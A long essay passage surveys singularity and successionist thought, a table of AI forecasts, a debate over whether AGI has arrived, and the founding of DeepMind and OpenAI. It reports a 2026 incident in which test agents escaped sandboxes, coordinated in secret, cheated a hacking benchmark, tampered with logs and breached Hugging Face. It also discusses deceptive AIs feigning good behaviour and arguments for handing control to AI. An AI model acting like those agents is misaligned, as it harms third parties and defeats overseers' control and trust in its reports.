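- Terran politicians will ban artilects whatever the institute says about safety, so it is pointless to fund the institute.
- Cosmic rays will damage circuits built at the scale of molecules, and a damaged artilect might develop unfriendly goals.
- Engineers will create artilects partly by "evolutionary engineering", in which programs vary and compete, and the results of this process are unpredictable.

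Supporters of Friendly AI answered the first argument by proposing to choose the machine's original goals, without having to predict all its later thoughts, since an AI usually has a reason to resist changes to its goals. *Why We Need Friendly AI* argues that giving a machine humane values is difficult but may be possible. De Garis was too quick to call the project ridiculous, but his second and fifth arguments remain strong. MIRI makes a similar complaint about the AI that developers now grow through training.

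The cosmic-ray argument is much weaker. Computers already store extra information to detect and correct damaged bits, and an AI could keep several copies of its goals and compare them.

33rd Square considers the argument about politicians the weakest of the five, because someone would build an artilect despite a ban. De Garis would find this hard to dispute, since the war he describes starts when Cosmists refuse to give up. If a ban might fail, safety research could still be useful. 33rd Square adds that it would be foolish to build such machines without trying to make them safe, even if the attempt might not work.

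De Garis complained more broadly that transhumanists expect technology to "augment humanity", whereas he thought it would "drown" it. He calculated that a cubic millimetre of sand, with every atom switching about a thousand trillion times a second, could compute a quintillion (10¹⁸) times faster than a human brain. He took the brain's speed to be 10¹⁶ bits per second, which gives the sand 10³⁴. But erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased a bit, the grain would need about 30 trillion watts, more than all of humanity uses. Computers that avoid erasing information could get round this limit in principle, though nobody knows how to turn a grain of sand into one. Machines could overwhelm people with far less computing power, so de Garis's warning may be right even if his estimate for the sand is wrong.

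### Cosmists who want to keep humans

Goertzel, an old friend of de Garis, has also called himself a cosmist, but he means something milder. In his 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto*, he gives joy, growth and choice as his central values. He expects some people to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers, and wants others to have the option of remaining human. His case for building AGI relies on its benefits to people, so it doesn't require accepting human extinction. But anyone who chose to remain human would depend on much more powerful minds to respect that choice.

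In a comment on Goertzel's 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco calls giving birth to artificial "mind children" humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". He thinks the universe will provide for both them and people, so he isn't asking humanity to die out. However, if creating successors is a duty, people need a much stronger reason to stop than if it is merely a good idea.

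### Accelerationists and worthy successors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 among mostly pseudonymous writers. The best known of them, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos. They argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and free markets help such systems grow, and that people should speed this process up. In early statements, they said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Even if physics favours these systems, that doesn't make them good. Many people who use the label want faster technological progress and less regulation, and have no interest in replacing humanity.

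E/acc's standing in 2026 is hard to measure because the movement has no membership list or agreed policy. Its attitude has certainly spread beyond the people who use the name. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about the people who build AI, reports that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and that start-ups gain prestige by promising to automate all human labour.

Daniel Faggella founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research (TechTarget, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He held a symposium on the subject and told *WIRED* that it was about a "posthuman transition", not AGI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity" (excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society).

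Faggella also discusses the idea of a worthy successor on his podcast, *The Trajectory*. In one episode, he interviews Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, about good posthuman futures. Faggella looks for two main traits in a successor: it should be conscious, and it should keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. In January 2026 he discussed these traits, and which kinds of succession to avoid, with the writer Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter. Unlike a simple accelerationist, someone who wants only a worthy successor has a reason to slow down if the machine developers are about to build looks unworthy.

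None of these camps is an organisation like MIRI or the Foresight Institute. Cosmism is a belief, e/acc is a loose online movement, and the worthy successor is mostly one man's project, with a podcast and occasional events. Emerj is a business that does other work.

The belief has nevertheless received a lot of attention in 2026. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls its holders "AI successionists" and argues for a new humanism to oppose them. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's headline overstates his article, which describes people who are fairly relaxed about the prospect rather than hoping for it.

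In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. This is a natural reading, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people after the handover.

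A related view is that people should give AI control and live under it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026), who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he thought superintelligence was unstoppable and was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo found that many people in the city regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Parekh (2026) uses a new word for this idea in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*. People who accept such a future may be giving up too much, but they aren't endorsing human extinction.

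Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, thinks the attention to successionists is misleading. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who would build entirely new minds to replace humanity from people who hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with AI or uploading their minds. Torres argues that both would end the present human species, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, who would still take up resources. Many transhumanists would reply that they want everyone to have a choice. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and considers it wholly implausible, but that is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and people can reject it without wanting extinction.

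### Would extinction be a loss?

The moral case for replacement starts from the idea that minds matter because of what they can experience and do, whatever their species. The Transhumanist Declaration's concern for all sentient beings, including artificial ones, has a similar basis. If machines could have richer feelings, deeper thoughts and better lives than people, a future full of them might be more valuable than a future full of humans. Someone who judges futures only by their total value could then accept human extinction if it led to such a future.

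David Shapiro, a writer who used to believe that AI should succeed humanity, still finds the arguments for it compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) points out that unless humans have something like souls, there is no scientific reason why they must always be superior to machines. That is probably true of ability, but greater ability would not by itself entitle machines to replace humans.

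The case also depends on whether the machines would be conscious. De Garis admits that critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose may be right that computing power alone can't produce a conscious mind. He answers that nature builds conscious brains out of molecules, so scientists will eventually learn to do the same. This is a reasonable argument that people could some day build a conscious machine, but it doesn't show that the first artilect would be conscious, since engineers might build it in a completely different way from a brain. If it weren't conscious, its descendants could fill the galaxy with nobody there to enjoy it. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and people who had handed over the world couldn't take it back.

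A careful successionist should fear most of the same machines that Yudkowsky fears, because even a conscious superintelligence could spend eternity making paper clips or suffer terribly. People who want a worthy successor therefore need developers to be able to choose an AI's goals, which MIRI says they can't do. According to Vox, successionists think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, but they would still have to align them with some other values or trust that great intelligence brings good ones.

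Even if AI successors would have wonderful lives, killing people to make way for them would still wrong those people, who have plans, children and friends they haven't agreed to give up. Consent could remove much of this objection. If everyone freely decided to have no more children and to leave the Earth to machines, nobody would have to die early. But billions of people won't all agree to this, and a majority can't consent on behalf of those who refuse. Even if everybody did agree, some people would mourn the end of humanity, much as they would mourn their own family without believing it was the best in the world.

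Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI or digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no survey, but a large majority would very likely oppose a takeover. Torres also suggests, as a hypothesis and not a recommendation, that an attempt to hand over power could lead to violent conflict. De Garis had predicted much the same thing 25 years earlier.

AI successors wouldn't need the Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. Successionists could therefore have nearly all the value they hope for without human extinction, which greatly weakens the moral case for accepting extinction. But a superintelligence would give up even that much sunlight only if it cared about people at least a little.

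## Which of their predictions have held up?

Everyone from MIRI to the Cosmists bases advice for the present on a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. Their older forecasts, a few of which have reached their deadlines, give some idea of how far to trust the newer ones. Fisher and Severini describe one from before the computer, by the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he calculated how fast coal output was doubling and concluded that all progress accelerates. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". People invented a great deal in that time, but no measure of progress became infinite.

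Most of the newer predictions are harder to judge. *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006), a blog post, quotes Vinge's 1993 claim that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman general intelligence. But Vinge predicted only the "technological means", and if somebody builds a superintelligence in 2028 with improved versions of 2023's chips and methods, Vinge's supporters could fairly claim that the means already existed in 2023. Vinge also allowed for a later date, writing in his 1993 paper that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

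In the table, "open" means the deadline hasn't passed. Yudkowsky's predictions come from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which quotes the originals. Kurzweil's forecast about computing power comes from *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter article.

| Who and when | Prediction | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Progress will resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | Wrong |
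| Moravec, 1988 | Robots as intelligent as people will be common within fifty years | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | Unclear, because of the word "means" |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology will arrive "no later than 2010" and by default cause human extinction | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | The institute's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Wrong |
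| De Garis, 2001 | People will split over building godlike machines, and a war will kill billions after 2050 | The argument has begun; the war is open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI will reach the human level in 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 of computing will do 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s | Open, but far behind |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity will come in 2045 | Open |
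| Omohundro, 2007 | Self-improving AIs will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, without any malice | Some early support |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small team will write a program that reprograms itself and starts an intelligence explosion | Looks wrong |
| Goertzel, 2025 | AGI will arrive around 2029, possibly a little sooner | Open |
| Goertzel, 2025 | Making language models bigger will not produce AGI | Disputed |

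### A brain in a basement

The best-known early date, 2010, was a target rather than a forecast, and Yudkowsky warned in *The Plan to Singularity* that it was "not the most likely date". The institute's 2001 estimate is a fairer test because it gave a range of years and identified the most likely ones. The institute called it only a guess that depended on funding, but the whole fifteen-year range has passed without the prediction coming true.

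Yudkowsky also expected to need very little hardware. In a mailing-list thread called *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he had once imagined humanity pooling its computers to build a seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He reasoned that a brain needs so many neurons working at once only because each one is slow, firing about 200 times a second. This cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of at least a thousand.

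Another member, Samantha Atkins, asked where the plans, staff and money were. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it, and that the institute would hire engineers once it had tax-exempt status and a more detailed design.

*The next 100 months*, a scenario from late 1999, illustrates how suddenly people in these circles imagined the result might come. In the scenario, the Singularity Institute, which didn't yet exist at the time of writing, starts running a seed AI one day in January 2008. The AI begins rewriting itself at nine in the morning, and an hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement.

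In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky still expected a small team to have some deep insights, work on them for a while and produce an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on how big the jump would be, he suggested that economic output might rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week once such an AI had nanotechnology.

He argued that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that chimpanzees do no science at all although their brains have nearly the same design as human ones. These are good reasons to think that a small change in design can matter enormously. But a compact design may still take a great deal of time and resources to discover and train. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and each brain then needs years of learning. Training a leading AI today takes far more chips and data than such a team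 would have.

MIRI's proposed treaty depends on this forecast being wrong, because inspectors who track chips would be unlikely to find a team with a few computers in a basement.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* admits to cherry-picking these examples and says a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He was about twenty when he predicted disaster from nanotechnology, and he has disowned his work from before 2003. A list like this could embarrass almost any pioneer, since people who make more bold claims also make more bold mistakes.

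Still, his nanotechnology forecast is uncomfortably similar to his current one, since in both he predicts that a new technology will probably kill everyone soon. The basement forecast is also harder to excuse, because he made it in his late twenties, after the change of mind that he says made him careful.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better than Yudkowsky's. Goertzel also expects AGI around 2029, but he cites Kurzweil's date and thinks the trends behind language models support it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. Goertzel's hopes for his own systems have held up less well. In the early 2010s he thought OpenCog was about half implemented, and he is now building its successor.

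The predicted date for the Singularity looks less likely to be right. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* describes the 2011 Singularity Summit, where hundreds of people gathered to hear about progress towards 2045. Kurzweil expected computer intelligence to be a billion times greater than that of all humanity by then. He based this prediction on extending the growth in how much computing a dollar buys.

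A graphics card that costs about $1,000 today does very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ by 2045, as Kurzweil predicts, that number would have to double about every six months for 19 years. If it doubled every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, $1,000 would buy about 700 times as much computing in 2045 as it does now. Kurzweil's prediction requires an increase of at least a hundred billion times. He expects the doublings to speed up, but they would have to speed up a lot to reach his figure.

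This matters less for the 2029 prediction, because developers have improved AI partly by spending far more on chips and partly by finding better methods, and a human-level AI could run in a data centre that costs billions of dollars. *Halfway to the Singularity* judges Kurzweil good at seeing the direction of change but less reliable the further ahead he looks. It also says he is not especially good at estimating how society will respond to inventions and is reluctant to admit mistakes.

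### Has AGI already arrived?

Kurzweil's predicted date for AGI was slightly too late if OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is right that the company has already reached it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model, on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Neither man is a neutral judge, because OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells AI chips.

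The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, so it compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Goertzel, who leads the society, has committed his career to a rival design, but the report credits Astra with some remarkable results.

The most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent with one that saves more of the model's reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

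Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which test practical work on a computer. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a different, more capable model produced it. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof. AGI Society rightly objects to crediting one system with the achievements of several.

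The society concludes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Some proposals, such as Alan Turing's imitation game, require only conversation. Others require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, or an AI to do the jobs people are paid for. A system could fail the second kind of test just because it has no hands, even if it passed the first.

The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said an AI that completed eight would provide strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of his criteria (Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sceptical too.

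*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses such critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write an earlier definition of AGI, and several of his ten tasks seem to require something closer to superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, since few people both write good novels and prove theorems. But one can doubt Brockman's claim without accepting Marcus's list. Brockman and Huang would have to show that Astra has the full range of human abilities, and nobody has yet tested it directly on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

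Goertzel's prediction that scaling up language models wouldn't be enough to reach AGI is even harder to settle. In 2025 he called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" that was useful for research papers, but he didn't think it was AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*. Astra doesn't directly test the prediction because it relies on more than scale. The 37-point difference between its two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the software around the model, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

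If a later language model with added memory, planning and tool use clearly qualified as AGI, Goertzel could say that the additions had made the difference. His prediction is testable only if he says in advance how much of these a system can have before he stops calling it a language model. He has conceded that the trends behind language models will probably contribute to AGI, so being wrong about these models would weaken his position less than it might seem.

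For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, whether AI is speeding up AI research matters more than whether Astra counts as AGI. Amodei has reported early signs of such a speedup. He has a commercial reason to exaggerate, although he was arguing for slower progress when he reported them.

Kurzweil, Hanson and Yudkowsky all expected AI to help with research, so early signs that it does can't show which of them is right. To test Yudkowsky's prediction of a chain reaction, researchers would have to measure how many further improvements each improvement in AI triggers, and separate that from the effect of buying more chips.

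### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence so far about danger comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated systems designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems and gained internet access. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. A very capable model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the tests.

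Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack over several days.

In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says there were about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days jointly researching how to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs.

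The investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI chose. But the behaviour had begun in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Outsiders therefore know much less about how the incident began than about how it ended. OpenAI still hasn't disclosed everything, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

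Soares considers such incidents early signs of the failure he predicts. He told Exame that the safety teams at AI companies are like alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which is useful but doesn't help anyone make a potion of immortality. He thinks that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once they could succeed, people would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

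The incident fits his theory in several ways. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a high score, and needed no hatred of it to do so. They treated the sandbox as an obstacle and took access to computers that weren't theirs, which is close to what Omohundro predicted in 2007. They also cooperated, as Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that capable AIs might. But these agents came from one company and were taking the same test, so they had much more reason to cooperate than AIs with different makers and tasks would.

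A competing interpretation is that the incident exposed correctable faults in systems that mostly do what people ask. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was finding out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune reports that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data and may not have considered this cheating. Its report came out in July, before the investigators described the attempts to alter the logs, which are harder to explain as innocent.

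OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. OpenAI plans to secure its research systems, read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, change how it trains them and respond to incidents faster. These measures could prevent a lot of harm. The motive for the attack was an ordinary one any teacher would recognise, which supports Collier's point that AI misbehaviour has rarely been alien.

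CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Stronger sandboxes would address at most half of that diagnosis, because they wouldn't remove a model's tendency to misbehave when it has the chance.

An incident like this is compatible with both readings, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Suppose a person gave MIRI's theory a 20 per cent chance beforehand, and thought such an incident was 90 per cent likely if the theory was right and 60 per cent likely if it was wrong. Afterwards they should give the theory about 27 per cent. Later evidence could be more informative. If developers fix these faults and stronger models also behave well in situations that nobody trained them for, the rival reading will look better. Soares's reading will look better if each fix stops one kind of cheating but the models then cheat in another way.

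The missed warnings are also evidence for both sides. Slow progress gave people time to see trouble coming, as Hanson and Collier would expect, and the first serious attack came from AIs far too weak to threaten humanity. But OpenAI didn't stop the attack, even though it had more than two months to do so.

### What would have proved each camp wrong

Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of AI development could easily have been proved wrong, so it would have earned more credit if it had held up. It left little room for a period of years in which hundreds of millions of people used AIs with roughly human abilities while several large companies competed to improve them. This has since happened, so the picture has failed, at least as an account of how AI would reach this point.

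MIRI's present theory is harder to refute. If an AI misbehaves, MIRI can call it an early sign of danger, and if it behaves well, MIRI can say it is pretending or too weak to do otherwise. This doesn't make the theory false, because a deceptive AI really would behave well. But it means good behaviour can't do much to reassure MIRI, and bad behaviour shouldn't count for much in the theory's favour either. MIRI does rule out one thing researchers could look for now, a reliable way to choose an AI's goals and confirm from its inner workings that it has them. If somebody found one and it kept working as models improved, the case for expecting extinction would be much weaker.

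Kurzweil's theory rules out both a long standstill and a sudden leap in AI, and neither has happened so far. Goertzel believes that intelligence tends to bring compassion, so on his view it is mildly surprising that such capable agents attacked a company for a test score, though he would probably blame how their developers trained them.

De Garis expected alarm to spread before machines became really intelligent, and people are now arguing about whether to build superintelligence. He expected household robots to start the argument, but chatbots and software agents did. Few of the people who want to build superintelligence say they would accept human extinction to get it, so his two camps describe the present dispute poorly. The war he predicted is still decades away by his own timetable.

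Researchers can't yet test the most important claim, that an AI able to defeat humanity would do so, because no present system is able to. They can put a weaker AI in a staged situation where it seems to have the chance and watch what it does. They would learn something if it attacked, but if it didn't, they would still have to find out whether it had good intentions or had noticed that the situation was staged, which will be harder the more intelligent the AI is.

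## How much have these organisations influenced AI companies, governments and the public?

The clearest influence any of these organisations had on an AI company was through the Singularity Summit, a conference. Demis Hassabis, a former game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk there about building AGI in August 2010. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that one of his slides showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time. He gave the talk partly as an excuse to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the Summit, and ask him for money. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Google bought the company in January 2014 for at least $600 million.

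Accounts of the introduction differ. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* reports that Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider reports that Hassabis won Thiel over at a party by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess, and that Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day. These accounts are broadly compatible, since the introduction could have come before the chess conversation.

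Legg was already involved in futurist circles. He had worked at Goertzel's company, Webmind, years before he argued with Yudkowsky about whether a careful team could build AGI first.

The Summit probably didn't give Hassabis his ambition. According to Hodson, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would write a program to beat the best human Go player, and he had been planning a career in AI since he was about twenty. In 2010 he needed one of the few investors who didn't think AGI was ridiculous, and Thiel supplied 70 per cent of the first money. Other investors joined later rounds, so Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, but it could easily have taken him longer.

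Thiel had said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was the Singularity taking too long, so he doesn't seem to have provided funding to promote caution. The institute's conference brought together people who feared AGI and people who wanted it soon, and it helped Thiel fund someone else who wanted it soon.

### OpenAI and the people who take credit for it

Elon Musk met Hassabis at a different conference, in 2012. Hassabis was trying to build superintelligence and was also one of the people who taught Musk to worry about it. According to *The control key* (2023), Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

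Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two years later. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also recommended it in a February 2015 blog post. He described superhuman machine intelligence there as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the follow-up post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI.

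That May, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman had accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, and he concluded that he should help build it. The email is unusually good evidence of his reasoning because he wrote it before anyone had a reputation to protect or a lawsuit to fight. OpenAI launched in December 2015.

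Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. When the trial began in April 2026, he told the jury that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" (Fortune (2026)). According to his testimony, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said that would be fine as long as the AI survived.

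The anecdote is weak evidence on its own, because Musk was the plaintiff and it presents him as the defender of humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said AI had to be kept from anyone trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit. But the documents support the core of his account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than the companies behind Google and Facebook.

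Altman also gave Yudkowsky some of the credit in a post from 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", got many in Altman's circle interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* cites the last phrase as evidence of Yudkowsky's importance.

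Some claims in Altman's post are better supported than others. Other sources confirm the part about DeepMind. Altman knows first-hand what influenced his own decision about OpenAI, but he doesn't say what Yudkowsky did, and the 2015 documents are more direct evidence for the influence of Bostrom's book and fear of Google. Nobody could sensibly rank Yudkowsky above the researchers who made neural networks work, and "more than anyone else" is a tease. Yudkowsky kept accusing Altman of endangering the world, and telling him he had helped was an effective way to annoy him.

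### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". If Altman's post is even partly right, Yudkowsky helped to start two of the companies building AGI, even though he is among the people most afraid of it.

The charge is that warning people about superintelligence leads some of them to try to build it. The warning has to convince them that superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful. Some of those convinced will be ambitious and rich, decide that they are more trustworthy than the people already working on it, and start a company. Their company then alarms the next set of founders. Google's purchase of DeepMind frightened Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, several of them worried about its approach to safety, founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer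 who was one of MIRI's main donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would stop people from holding back. Fisher and Severini think the belief that AGI is coming now produces some of this pressure, because anyone who is sure of it has a reason to get there first. Even careful warnings can have this effect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for AI safety for years, told the court in Musk's case that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" (ABC News). An investor could take his warning as a reason to invest.

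However, much of the race would have happened without these organisations. Geoffrey Hinton's students at the University of Toronto started the boom in neural networks in 2012 by winning an image-recognition contest, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither result came out of the singularity movement. Google's ambitions in AI didn't depend on Yudkowsky either. Hodson reports that Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and that Page said early on that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

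The warnings probably changed how many serious competitors there were and what kind of people led them. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its language models in the laboratory for longer, because no rival would have pushed it to release them. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, though nobody can measure it. Even a small delay can matter a good deal. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, losing two years of it leaves a risk of about 25 per cent instead of 20.

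That calculation assumes the safety research would have existed anyway, but the same people created a lot of it. Some LessWrong readers think the world did rather well to get DeepMind and OpenAI as its leading laboratories, because the alternative was AGI from a bank or technology company that had never heard the argument that AGI is dangerous. Their view is reasonable, but it depends on whether founders who worry about extinction behave differently under pressure. Altman worried about extinction in 2015, and OpenAI still missed the warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

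The charge seems partly true. It is also a criticism of warning the most capable AI builders first and trusting them to be careful. MIRI has since moved to warning governments and the public.

### Institutes, donors and recruits

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, was probably the movement's best route to respectability. An Oxford philosopher could get a hearing from officials who would not have read a mailing list about seed AI. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, and Fisher and Severini say it hugely influenced elite opinion on existential risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers advise governments and companies, also grew out of the institute. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Much of its influence continued, because its former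 staff had by then spread through AI companies and policy groups.

The Future of Life Institute took on the public campaigning. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded it in 2014, and Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in January 2015. Many AI researchers signed its 2015 open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which called for research but no restrictions. Its 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The 2025 signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

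As AI improved, the requests became more demanding and prominent people became more willing to sign them. None of the three got AI companies to do what it asked, except for some of the research.

MIRI's money has come from fairly few people, who made their fortunes in technology. Thiel was an important early donor, and Tallinn has supported it for many years. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave it several million dollars. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave about $15.6 million, MIRI's largest donation up to then, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave about $4.4 million. Even the $15.6 million was less than 3 per cent of what Google paid for DeepMind in 2014, so MIRI can't have gained its influence by outspending others.

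Peter Thiel, a MIRI donor, has also changed his mind about the organisation. In September 2025 he gave a series of private lectures on the Antichrist. According to Gizmodo, he said that in this century the Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Thiel still wanted faster progress, much as he had in 2009, but MIRI's position had changed.

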